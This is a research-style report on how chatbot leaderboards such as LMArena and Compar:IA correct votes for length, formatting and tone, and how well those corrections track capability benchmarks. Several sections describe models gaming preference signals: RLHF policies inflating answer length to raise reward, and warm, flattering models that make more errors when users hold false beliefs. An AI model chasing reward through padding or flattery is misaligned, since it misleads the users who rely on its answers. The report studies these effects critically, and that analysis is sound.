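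Arena's length feature divides the difference between two answers' token counts by their sum, so it measures relative difference. Before the final rescaling, the feature is 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term depends on the difference itself, so it would be the same for both pairs. With Arena's feature, an answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33 before rescaling.

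To see how $\gamma$ is estimated, suppose models A and B meet in many battles. Their strengths $\beta$ account for how often A beats B overall. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, the fit raises the length coefficient. Now suppose that coefficient is 0.249 and A's answers are one rescaled unit longer than B's in every battle. If A wins 57% of the votes, its log-odds are 0.28, of which length accounts for 0.249. The remaining 0.03 corresponds to a win rate of 51%, so style control would treat the two models as almost equal.

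All models share the same $\gamma$, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. Arena can therefore adjust the score of a model whose answers are always much longer than its rivals', but only by assuming that length affects votes for that model as it does for the others. Sharing $\gamma$ also limits the truncation trick that worked on AlpacaEval. A model that shortens its answers gets an upward adjustment of $\gamma$ times the difference in length, however many votes the short answers lose, and a single model has little influence on $\gamma$.

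### The first results

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with Markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect of the style features. LMSYS doesn't define its rescaling, but if it is the usual division by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of votes when the models are equally strong. That would be an advantage of about 43 points on the Elo-style scale. The list coefficient falls by almost three quarters when length is added to the regression, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Much of the apparent preference for lists could therefore be a preference for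 length, or for something else that longer answers contain.

These coefficients describe voters in 2024, but the effect on the ranking shows how much can depend on the choice of features.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
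| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leaderboard allowed ties at the time, and the first five of these models shared sixth place. Style control spread them from fourth to eighteenth. Models with such close scores can change places after a modest adjustment, so the large moves in rank don't imply equally large moves in score. (Arena has since given each model a unique rank. Arena now reports statistical ties separately, as the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold.)

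Claude 3 Opus rose much further after the Markdown correction than after the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's adjustment depends on the coefficient multiplied by how far the model's style differs from that of its rivals, so a plausible explanation is that Opus used little formatting but wrote answers of fairly ordinary length.

In the Arena's hard-prompts category, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first, raised Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th, and dropped GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th. These changes fit the anecdotal impressions that prompted the work. LMSYS did not have the answers checked for correctness, so it could not test whether the models that rose were also right more often.

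### Llama 4 and the effect of tone

In April 2025, Meta's newly released Llama 4 showed what a developer could gain by tuning a model to the Arena's voters. LMArena announced that Meta's leaderboard entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, and promised to test the downloadable version of Maverick and tighten its own policies. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog.

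Two weeks later, on April 22, LMArena published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended style control to the number of emoji and the chatbot's tone, two cues that formatting counts miss. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. It received the whole conversation, with instructions to classify only the chatbot's side and ignore whether the topic was happy or sad. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm, factual and objective.

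Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggested that some users had asked for insults ("Roast me") and preferred the chatbot that delivered them.

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. But these win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer. If the strongest models happened to be the cheerful ones, very positive answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone. The regression is better evidence because it estimates the effect of tone and the strength of each model together. A positive tone still had a strong effect on votes in the regression after Arena removed the formatting features. When the regression controlled for formatting, tone and emoji, Grok-3 and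 the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

This correction may bring ratings closer to correctness, since the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues made more errors, especially when the user stated a false belief. A reply that contradicts a user may also seem dismissive or critical, which Gemini's instructions define as a negative tone. If voters penalise such a reply for its tone, the correction restores some of the lost credit. But it would also raise the rating of a chatbot that is merely rude, and Arena did not check which kind of reply was more common.

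Adjusting for tone could not have corrected the Llama 4 entry, because voters had judged a different model from the Maverick that users downloaded. Only new votes on the released version could determine its score.

### Becoming the default, and exceptions to it

Style control began as an optional view and probably became the default for text between late February and mid-July 2025. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, made after Grok-3 was added, still lists the plain rank first, with the style-controlled rank in a separate column. By August 26, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* treats the plain regression as an exception to the normal procedure. The changelog starts on July 14 and has no entry for the switch, which suggests that the switch happened before then. In October 2026, the third-party site LLM Reference still labelled the style-controlled text ranking as the default view.

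Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The rankings for web development, images and video have only one version. LMArena has also released the code that computes the rankings, which treats style features as one type of "contextual features" that anyone can add to the regression. In principle, a reader who disagrees with the four original cues can rerun the analysis on the published votes with different ones.

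Sentiment doesn't seem to have become one of the standard style controls, at least not quickly. Arena announced in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which introduced 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, described the data supplied for style control as token and Markdown counts. The style coefficients were fairly stable over that period.

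The exception on August 26 was the search leaderboard, which ranks models that answer with the help of web searches. Arena had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it returned that leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry regression while it studied the difference. It did not say which effects differed. A style correction estimated on one kind of question can be wrong for another. Length, for example, could plausibly be more informative about search answers, because a longer one may draw on more sources.

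In May 2026, Arena extended the regression again, this time for biases that have nothing to do with how an answer looks. It had been converting 10% of one-to-one chats into battles, in which two randomly chosen models continued a conversation that was already under way. Two patterns appeared in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each to the rankings for text, vision, search and documents. One natural way to write the extended model is

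$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k + \delta D + \kappa S$$

where $D$ is 1 if the vote comes from such a battle and A is the answer on the left, and $S$ is $+1$ if only A shares a developer with the earlier turns, $-1$ if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

The position term is the easiest leaderboard correction to defend. Displaying an answer on the left doesn't make it more accurate, so removing the effect loses no information about quality. The developer term is less clear-cut. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won more often in later turns if the earlier answers came from other Gemini models. Gemini models may really be better at continuing conversations in their own style, so this advantage doesn't show that voters were biased. Removing it is still reasonable for a ranking of models in general, because chance decided which models got a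 favourable start.

Arena's newest rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks with tools. It uses records of what happens in a session, such as whether a command fails, or whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or asks for another attempt. A failed command is more closely related to correctness than a vote for the nicer of two answers. But a download is still a user's decision, and an attractive file can contain errors.

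These signals need corrections too. Until September 30, 2026, Arena's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that was right the first time earned none. The revised score covers every turn that can be judged. On October 12, Arena made a similar change to its score for command-line use, which had measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and gave no credit to a model that made none. The new score counts failures per command, as identified by an LLM judge, because the old rules had flagged harmless results such as empty searches and missed some real errors.

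### Style control for an LLM judge

The same regression can correct a language model judge's preferences. *Arena-Hard-Auto* is an automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced it and used language models to extract the prompts from large collections of real conversations, including the Arena's. In version 0.1, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4-0314 by default, according to the documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, which also announces style control as a new feature.

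The correction adds the Arena's style features to a regression on the judge's verdicts. The coefficients then measure GPT-4 Turbo's style preferences, which may differ from people's. If a judge has a stronger preference for long answers than the voters do, its length coefficient is larger and the correction changes its ranking more.

Applying style control to both the judge's ranking and the human votes allows a fairer comparison than the one behind AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98, which compared a judge's corrected ranking with uncorrected human votes. Researchers can then test whether the judge and the voters agree after both rankings are adjusted for length and formatting.

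### Choices that determine what is removed

LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational. In its example, an answer that works through the steps of a reasoning question is longer and also more likely to be good. Voters who prefer it may be responding to the reasoning, but the regression can assign part of their preference to length. In August 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Eight months later, Arena still described its analysis of tone as observational.

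LMSYS calls length a *confounder*, but admits that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A confounder is usually a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Because the model itself determines how long its answers are, "mediator", the term Dubois and colleagues use, fits better. The adjusted score is therefore a direct effect rather than the better measure of a model's "intrinsic ability" that LMSYS hoped for.

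Cues that Arena leaves out of the regression, such as confident wording and flattery, still count in a model's favour unless they correlate with a cue it includes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls the company's own leaderboard for a different set of features: length, Markdown and loading time. Impatient voters may mark down a slow answer even if it is no worse, and models that reason at length before replying are particularly at risk.

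Under this normalisation, a pair of answers with 20 and 40 tokens gets 17 times the correction of a pair with 500 and 520, before rescaling. That is sensible if voters respond to relative length, but too much if they mainly react to the extra reading, which is 20 tokens in both cases. The formula gives odd results for formatting, where counts of zero are common. As written, if one answer has no bold phrases, it gives the other the maximum value of 1 whether that answer has one or thirty. If neither answer has any, it divides zero by zero, so the software needs a separate rule for that case.

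The length term is also linear, so it treats extra words as always helping or always hurting. A single coefficient can't represent voters who prefer 300 words to 100 but dislike 900. If the coefficient is positive, the correction lowers the score of a model that writes 900 words, even though that length was already losing it votes.

Finally, the overall ranking uses one length coefficient for all users and topics, although LMArena also calculated separate style coefficients for categories of prompt. Suppose the length coefficient should be 0.40 for creative writing and 0.10 for mathematics, and the two categories supply equal numbers of votes, so that the overall fit gives about 0.25. A model that is one unit longer than its rivals on mathematics then loses 0.15 too much, or 26 points, while a model that is one unit longer on creative writing keeps 26 points that it gained from length. The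 errors cancel only for models with the same extra length in both categories. The regression also treats all users as having the same taste, even if one is a student who wants every step and another is a programmer who wants one line of code.

### Selective testing

Style control adjusts votes for differences in style between answers, but it can't correct for how a developer chose which model to enter, the subject of the best-known criticism of the Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors' judgments about billions of dollars now depended on the Arena's scores.

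*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models. The researchers alleged that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience of submitting models.

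Picking the best result is partly picking for luck, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and so contains some random error. If a company tests many equally good variants, the top scorer will usually be one with a favourable error. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It dismisses a figure of more than 100 points as coming from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread.

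LMArena's estimate is plausible. In the early-2025 copy of the leaderboard, Grok-3's score had a margin of error of 5 to 6 points after 9,871 votes. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about 10 points, or a standard error of 5. The highest score among 50 equally good entries should then be about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, too high. With only 1,000 votes per entry, the overestimate would be nearer 20 points.

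The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, though the case where they differ is probably more important. LMArena argues that any non-trivial gain in that case must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But "better" here means preferred by more voters. If 27 variants differ in tone, confidence and willingness to agree with the user, a developer who picks the winner selects for all of these at once. New votes don't remove this kind of advantage, because new voters have the same preferences. Style control removes the part that appears in token counts and Markdown.

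Singh and colleagues also objected to how the Arena distributed its data, which developers can use for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of it. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much among human voters. That objection is fair, but the large gain is still concerning because Arena-Hard's prompts were taken from the Arena.

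Some of the disagreement is about definitions. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% by its official count, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose developers release only the weights. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit several variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It agreed to state the rules more clearly, mark which models it had retired, and label some scores as provisional. Since September 2025, if developers first tested a model anonymously, the leaderboard has tagged its score "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after release.

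Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing the score of every tested variant and capping how many a company can test at once, for example at three. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts neither recommendation. Developers may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. The policy is stricter about the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer that launches a model on the Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

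## Whether style-adjusted rankings agree better with accuracy tests

LMSYS showed that style control changed the ranking, but not that it made the ranking more accurate. In a preprint dated September 30, 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues ranked the same models on the French arena Compar:IA with and without style control, then measured how closely each ranking agreed with seven capability benchmarks. Style control did not improve the agreement, although the comparison covered few models.

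### The Compar:IA votes

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, continue the conversation if they like, then pick a winner or declare a tie. The study uses the 137,293 French-language votes with a winner. The models were paired at random in 72% of these votes, and visitors chose the pair themselves in another 19%.

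About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. The finished conversations therefore included text that the voter had not yet seen, so Zilinskas and colleagues reconstructed each answer as it stood when the vote was cast. They then counted its bold passages, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji, and measured its length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. They measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words within a moving 50-word window, because longer answers repeat more words and would otherwise score lower.

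Their regression adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's does, but it uses the plain difference between the two answers instead of the relative difference, so the coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. The table gives the change in a model's odds of winning when its answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival's. A 19% increase in the odds raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

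| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The first two columns use 137,113 votes on 116 models. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that have every measurement. The smaller sample does not explain the drop for bold text, because the estimate on those same votes was +20.4% before the regression included length and language. Answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more lists, so each estimate depends on which other features the regression includes.

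Vocabulary variety has the largest association, but it may reflect substance as well as style, since an answer that uses precise technical terms will score higher on it. When Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, the association fell only to +13.3%, but this leaves most specialist vocabulary in place. A regression that controls for vocabulary could therefore remove some of the effect of an answer's substance.

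Length mattered much more for short answers. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 44.6% increase in the odds among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among those above the median length. A single linear coefficient, such as Arena's, averages over this difference.

### Subjects, requests and longer conversations

The association with bold was larger for some subjects where errors can do serious harm. It was +43.9% for law and +36.0% for health, compared with +22.3% across all subjects by the same method. It was highest for politics, at +63.7%, and lowest for education, at +15.0%. Among types of request, advice had the largest association, at +38.9%. If bold text sways people regardless of content, that is worrying in these areas, because someone asking for legal or medical advice often can't check the answer. But bold text in a medical answer may also mark the warning the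 reader most needs to see.

These breakdowns are exploratory. Zilinskas and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the smaller groups have wide margins of error, so the order of the subjects is unreliable. They used keyword rules to sort requests by type, but nobody has validated those rules on these data, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other". The advice group has only 2,618 votes.

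Bold had a much weaker association with votes in longer conversations, at +7.4% when people voted after two or more turns compared with +30.1% after one. With length and language in the regression, the figures were +3.1% and +15.8%. The associations with length and vocabulary variety did not differ significantly between the two groups. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in what they ask or how carefully they read. Controlling for the subject of the conversation left the pattern almost unchanged, which rules out differences in subject as the explanation but not differences in how carefully users read.

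### How far the models moved

Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Many of these moves reflect small differences in score between models. Controlling for formatting changed which model was rated higher in only 5.3% of the battles.

Compar:IA's leaderboard applies style control by default. On July 27, 2026, turning it off moved GPT-5.3 from 1st to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to 2nd. Anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead will find the default ranking more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from prior beliefs and other evaluations.

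By contrast, style control made the rankings of two Gemini models agree less with their benchmark scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. The raw leaderboard nevertheless ranked Flash 5th and Pro 15th. With style control, Flash ranked 12th and Pro 27th, so Flash stayed ahead and the gap grew from 10 places to 15.

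### Agreement with capability benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation of each ranking with the Epoch index and six benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2 has abstract puzzles. LiveBench covers a range of tasks and regularly replaces its questions. SciCode and Aider Polyglot test programming.

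| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled | Change from formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
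| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Formatting control lowered all seven correlations, and the interval for every change includes zero. The fuller adjustment lowered six and raised only the one with Aider Polyglot. Its declines were larger than those from formatting control on most benchmarks, but their intervals also include zero. The Epoch index has the interval closest to excluding zero, from −0.199 to +0.005 for a change of −0.081.

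With ten models, swapping two neighbours in the arena ranking that are four places apart on the benchmark changes the correlation by 0.048. That one swap would account for the whole decline on ARC-AGI-2. The declines on the small samples are therefore very weak evidence, as improvements of similar size would have been.

The two larger samples are more informative because their intervals limit how much formatting control could have helped. For the Epoch index, the interval allows an increase from 0.717 to about 0.77, but hardly a much larger one. For GPQA Diamond, the upper end is about 0.79. Formatting control could still have helped or harmed modestly.

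The seven declines out of seven are not independent results, because every row uses the same two arena rankings and probably many of the same models, and the Epoch index is itself calculated from other benchmarks. If the rows were independent and each were equally likely to rise or decline, all seven would decline less than 1% of the time, but that calculation doesn't apply here.

The comparison also leaves out some models whose ranks changed most. Zilinskas and colleagues matched a model only if the arena and the benchmark had tested the same version, without substituting a related release or a different reasoning setting. This avoids comparing one model's votes with another model's test results, but neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 had a match in the Epoch data. The comparison therefore cannot show whether style control was right to put GPT-5.3 first.

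These benchmarks don't cover everything a French visitor means by correctness. A model may give excellent answers about tenancy law and do poorly on FrontierMath. Benchmark testers may also have run a model with different instructions or more computing time than the arena gave it.

Zilinskas and colleagues ran the same comparison against LMArena's human-preference rankings. Formatting control raised all four correlations, by 0.008 to 0.072, though again none of the changes was statistically clear. Still, agreement with LMArena's votes rose while agreement with capability tests fell, so it is risky to use agreement with votes as a substitute for agreement with capability tests.

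### LLM judges and wrong answers

An LLM judge's preferences may agree with accuracy tests even less than people's votes do. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared eight leading models on two preference rankings and two collections of tests with known answers, LiveBench and HELM. The two test collections correlated with each other at 0.94. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated with them at 0.65 and 0.68, and Arena-Hard-Auto's LLM judge at 0.51 and 0.40. The abstract's conclusion that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong for eight models, because a correlation of 0.51 in a sample of that size is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.9.

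Feuer and colleagues' experiment with altered answers is more convincing. They took their top-scoring model's answers and changed all of them in one respect at a time. To change the style, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim. To introduce errors, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for instance by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o mini then judged the results.

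| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as an error in every answer. It is hard to think of a purpose for which a false answer is so much better than a rude one, although a sarcastic answer to a polite question is a real fault. Extreme compression may also have lost some information despite the instruction. The judge barely penalized repetitive wording. If people are similar, French voters' preference for varied vocabulary probably has more to do with what the words convey than with the variety itself, but one language model is weak evidence about people.

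Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness before choosing a winner. Across models, style scores correlated with the overall result at 0.999, and correctness scores at 0.88. This doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts, since a judge that favors an answer for any reason may rate it highly on every criterion.

Training on preferences can raise a model's Arena-Hard-Auto score while lowering its knowledge score. Feuer and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to three models and tested them on *SOS-Bench*, a collection of existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. The Arena-Hard-Auto score of the model trained on Magpie data rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, though its safety score rose by 5 points and its instruction-following score by about 2. The other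 two models also gained on Arena-Hard-Auto, and their knowledge scores fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points.

These scores come from raw judge preferences, so they show how much a correction would have to fix, but not whether style control fixes it. A length or formatting term would also have missed the strongest effect in the experiment, because neither measures sarcasm.

### Tastes estimated from Arena votes

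*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, analyzes LMArena votes as an economist would analyze choices between products. Using English-language battles from 2024 and 2025, it jointly estimates how much users value an answer's presentation and how much they value the benchmark scores of the model that wrote it. Unlike ordinary style control, it lets these preferences vary between users and between prompts.

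After accounting for length, formatting and tone, Caoui found that users still preferred answers from models with higher benchmark scores. Ten extra points on a 100-point index of seven benchmarks raised an answer's value to users by 0.34 on the log-odds scale. Caoui does not compare raw and adjusted rankings, so we can't tell from this result whether adjusting for style makes rankings agree better with benchmark scores.

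A regression that assumes all users share the same tastes can badly understate how strongly many people feel about length, because its single coefficient combines opposing preferences. Under that assumption, one standard deviation of extra length (roughly 1,200 tokens) was worth 0.09. When tastes could vary, the average was 0.69, as much as 20 points on the benchmark index. The variation around that average implies that about a quarter of users prefer the shorter answer to a typical prompt.

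The link between benchmark scores and users' preferences also depends on the kind of prompt. On every kind of prompt, users valued answers from models with high knowledge scores. High coding scores were an advantage on mathematics and coding prompts, but a disadvantage on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. A low correlation between an arena and SciCode may therefore mean only that most visitors were not asking for scientific code.

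Caoui attributes 61% of the benefit that users gained from better models between July 2024 and July 2025 to capabilities and 39% to presentation. That split depends on counting length as presentation, though Caoui acknowledges that longer answers are probably also more complete and accurate. Caoui promises a version that counts length as part of a model's intelligence, but the appendix for it is still blank in the draft.

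### Bias or quality

The same difficulty affects the Compar:IA results, because controlling for formatting may remove a bias, a sign of quality or some of each.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher raw ratings use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), and that the correlation was still 0.46 after style control. This is consistent with formatting and quality being correlated, but formatting may have influenced the votes that produced the ratings. They also found that bold had its largest association with votes among the lowest-rated models, which could happen if weak models used bold to disguise weak answers. This finding is no more conclusive, because the same votes determined which models counted as low-rated.

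Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of learning, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply material. Bold text can help a reader find the main claim, which is useful if the claim is right. However, the participants were studying a single text, not choosing between two that might disagree.

The benchmark comparison slightly supports the quality interpretation, at least for the models it covers, but it is too weak to settle the matter. More votes of the same kind would not help much, because formatting and content would still overlap in the same way.

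### Randomising the formatting

An experiment could break this overlap. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical content. In the simplest version, two models answer a prompt as usual, and the site tosses a coin for each answer to decide whether to display its headings and bold text or show the same words plain. The analysis then needs one extra term:

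$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \tau(F_A - F_B)$$

Here $F$ is 1 for an answer displayed with formatting and 0 for a plain one. Because a coin flip determines $F$, it isn't systematically related to correctness, length or the model's ability, so $\tau$ measures the effect of the formatting itself on votes. Ordinary style control estimates its coefficient from answers that also differ in many other ways.

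Comparing $\tau$ with the ordinary coefficient on the same scale would show how much style control overcorrects. If $\tau$ is as large as the ordinary coefficient, the regression removes only the effect of formatting. If $\tau$ is close to zero, the regression removes credit that voters gave for something else in the answer. If $\tau$ lies in between, an arena could subtract only $\tau$ from its ratings.

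If formatting raised the odds of winning by 19%, the experiment would need only about 1,000 votes between a formatted and a plain answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Compar:IA has collected more than a hundred times that number. Zilinskas and colleagues also suggest comparing single-turn with multi-turn conversations. If formatting mainly influences people who have little else to judge by, it should change more votes after one turn than after several. They also suggest recording how long consenting users look at each part of an answer.

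Even $\tau$ would not show whether formatting misleads people or helps them. To find that out, the experiment would also have to vary correctness by putting an error into some answers, as Feuer and colleagues did. Voters are rewarding appearance if formatting helps wrong answers as much as right ones. But if formatting widens the lead of right answers over wrong ones, it is helping voters see which answer is right, and removing its effect makes the ranking less accurate.

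Some earlier experiments come close to this design. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations, but the longer ones also contained more content. The rewrites by Feuer and colleagues kept the claims fixed, but a language model was the judge. A site can remove bold text without changing a word, but length would be hard to randomise in any version of the design because extra words add either information or padding.

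### Publishing both rankings

Without such an experiment, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena already does for text. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation, though not which position is right. Readers who see GPT-5.3 ranked both 1st and 47th know to look for other evidence, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only the default ranking.

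The benchmark correlations describe existing models, but rankings also affect what developers build next, which is a separate argument for style control. If bold text wins votes and votes attract customers, developers have a reason to add more of it, and an adjusted ranking weakens that incentive. Zilinskas and colleagues raise the concern about incentives but cannot measure the effect with their data.

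They also advise arenas to state clearly what an adjustment removes and to choose the features in advance. Otherwise, operators could try several adjustments and keep the one whose result they liked best. GPT-5.3 gains 18 places when the regression controls for formatting, and 43 when it also controls for length and language.

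## Training reward models to score quality apart from length

A preference for length does more damage in a reward model than on a leaderboard, because it shapes the chatbot itself and not just how people compare finished chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have therefore tried to train reward models whose scores don't depend on length.

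### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with a deliberately worse reply generated by a model.

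They grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward within each group. Any gain within a group is an improvement in reward at similar length. The rest of the gain came from answers getting longer.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
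|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

Length therefore accounts for about 98%, 47% and 73% of the gains. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. In a second run with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, 15.1% of the gain remained when comparing answers of equal length. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

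The last column comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with a formula for length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Training on length alone achieved about the same win rates as training on the learned reward. The length reward was 1 for an answer at the target length $L$ and 0.5 for an answer half as long. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. To measure win rates, 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before PPO.

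The annotators didn't always prefer longer text, though. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Length-only training also did worse on those two datasets without the penalty for departing from the original model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The answers from length-only training may therefore have been better in some ways besides length. But judging by these annotators' preferences, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences added almost nothing to what a word count achieved. The study did not check whether the answers were correct.

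The preference data favoured length only mildly, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet the rewards for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Because length is easy to learn, a slight imbalance in the data can become a strong length bias in the model.

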